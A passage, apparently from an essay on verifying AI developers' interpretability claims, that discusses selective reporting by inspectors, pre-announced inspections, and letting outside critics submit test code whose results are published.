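$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

and learning that somebody confirmed it then raises belief only to about 0.85. Announcing each inspection before it starts, as OpenAI did with its four assessors, makes a missing report noticeable.

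Even after an honest inspection, other outsiders can't check the finding themselves. If an inspector confirmed the eye feature using only drawings with eyes, a reader who noticed the flaw would have to persuade Anthropic to give someone access again. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't need permission to add composite numbers to the prime-number test, and anyone who doubts Nanda's results on Qwen can download the model and test them.

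A developer could narrow this difference by accepting test code from critics it didn't choose and publishing every submission with its result or the reason for refusing it. Critics would still depend on the developer to run the code honestly, but an embedded evaluator could watch the tests being run.
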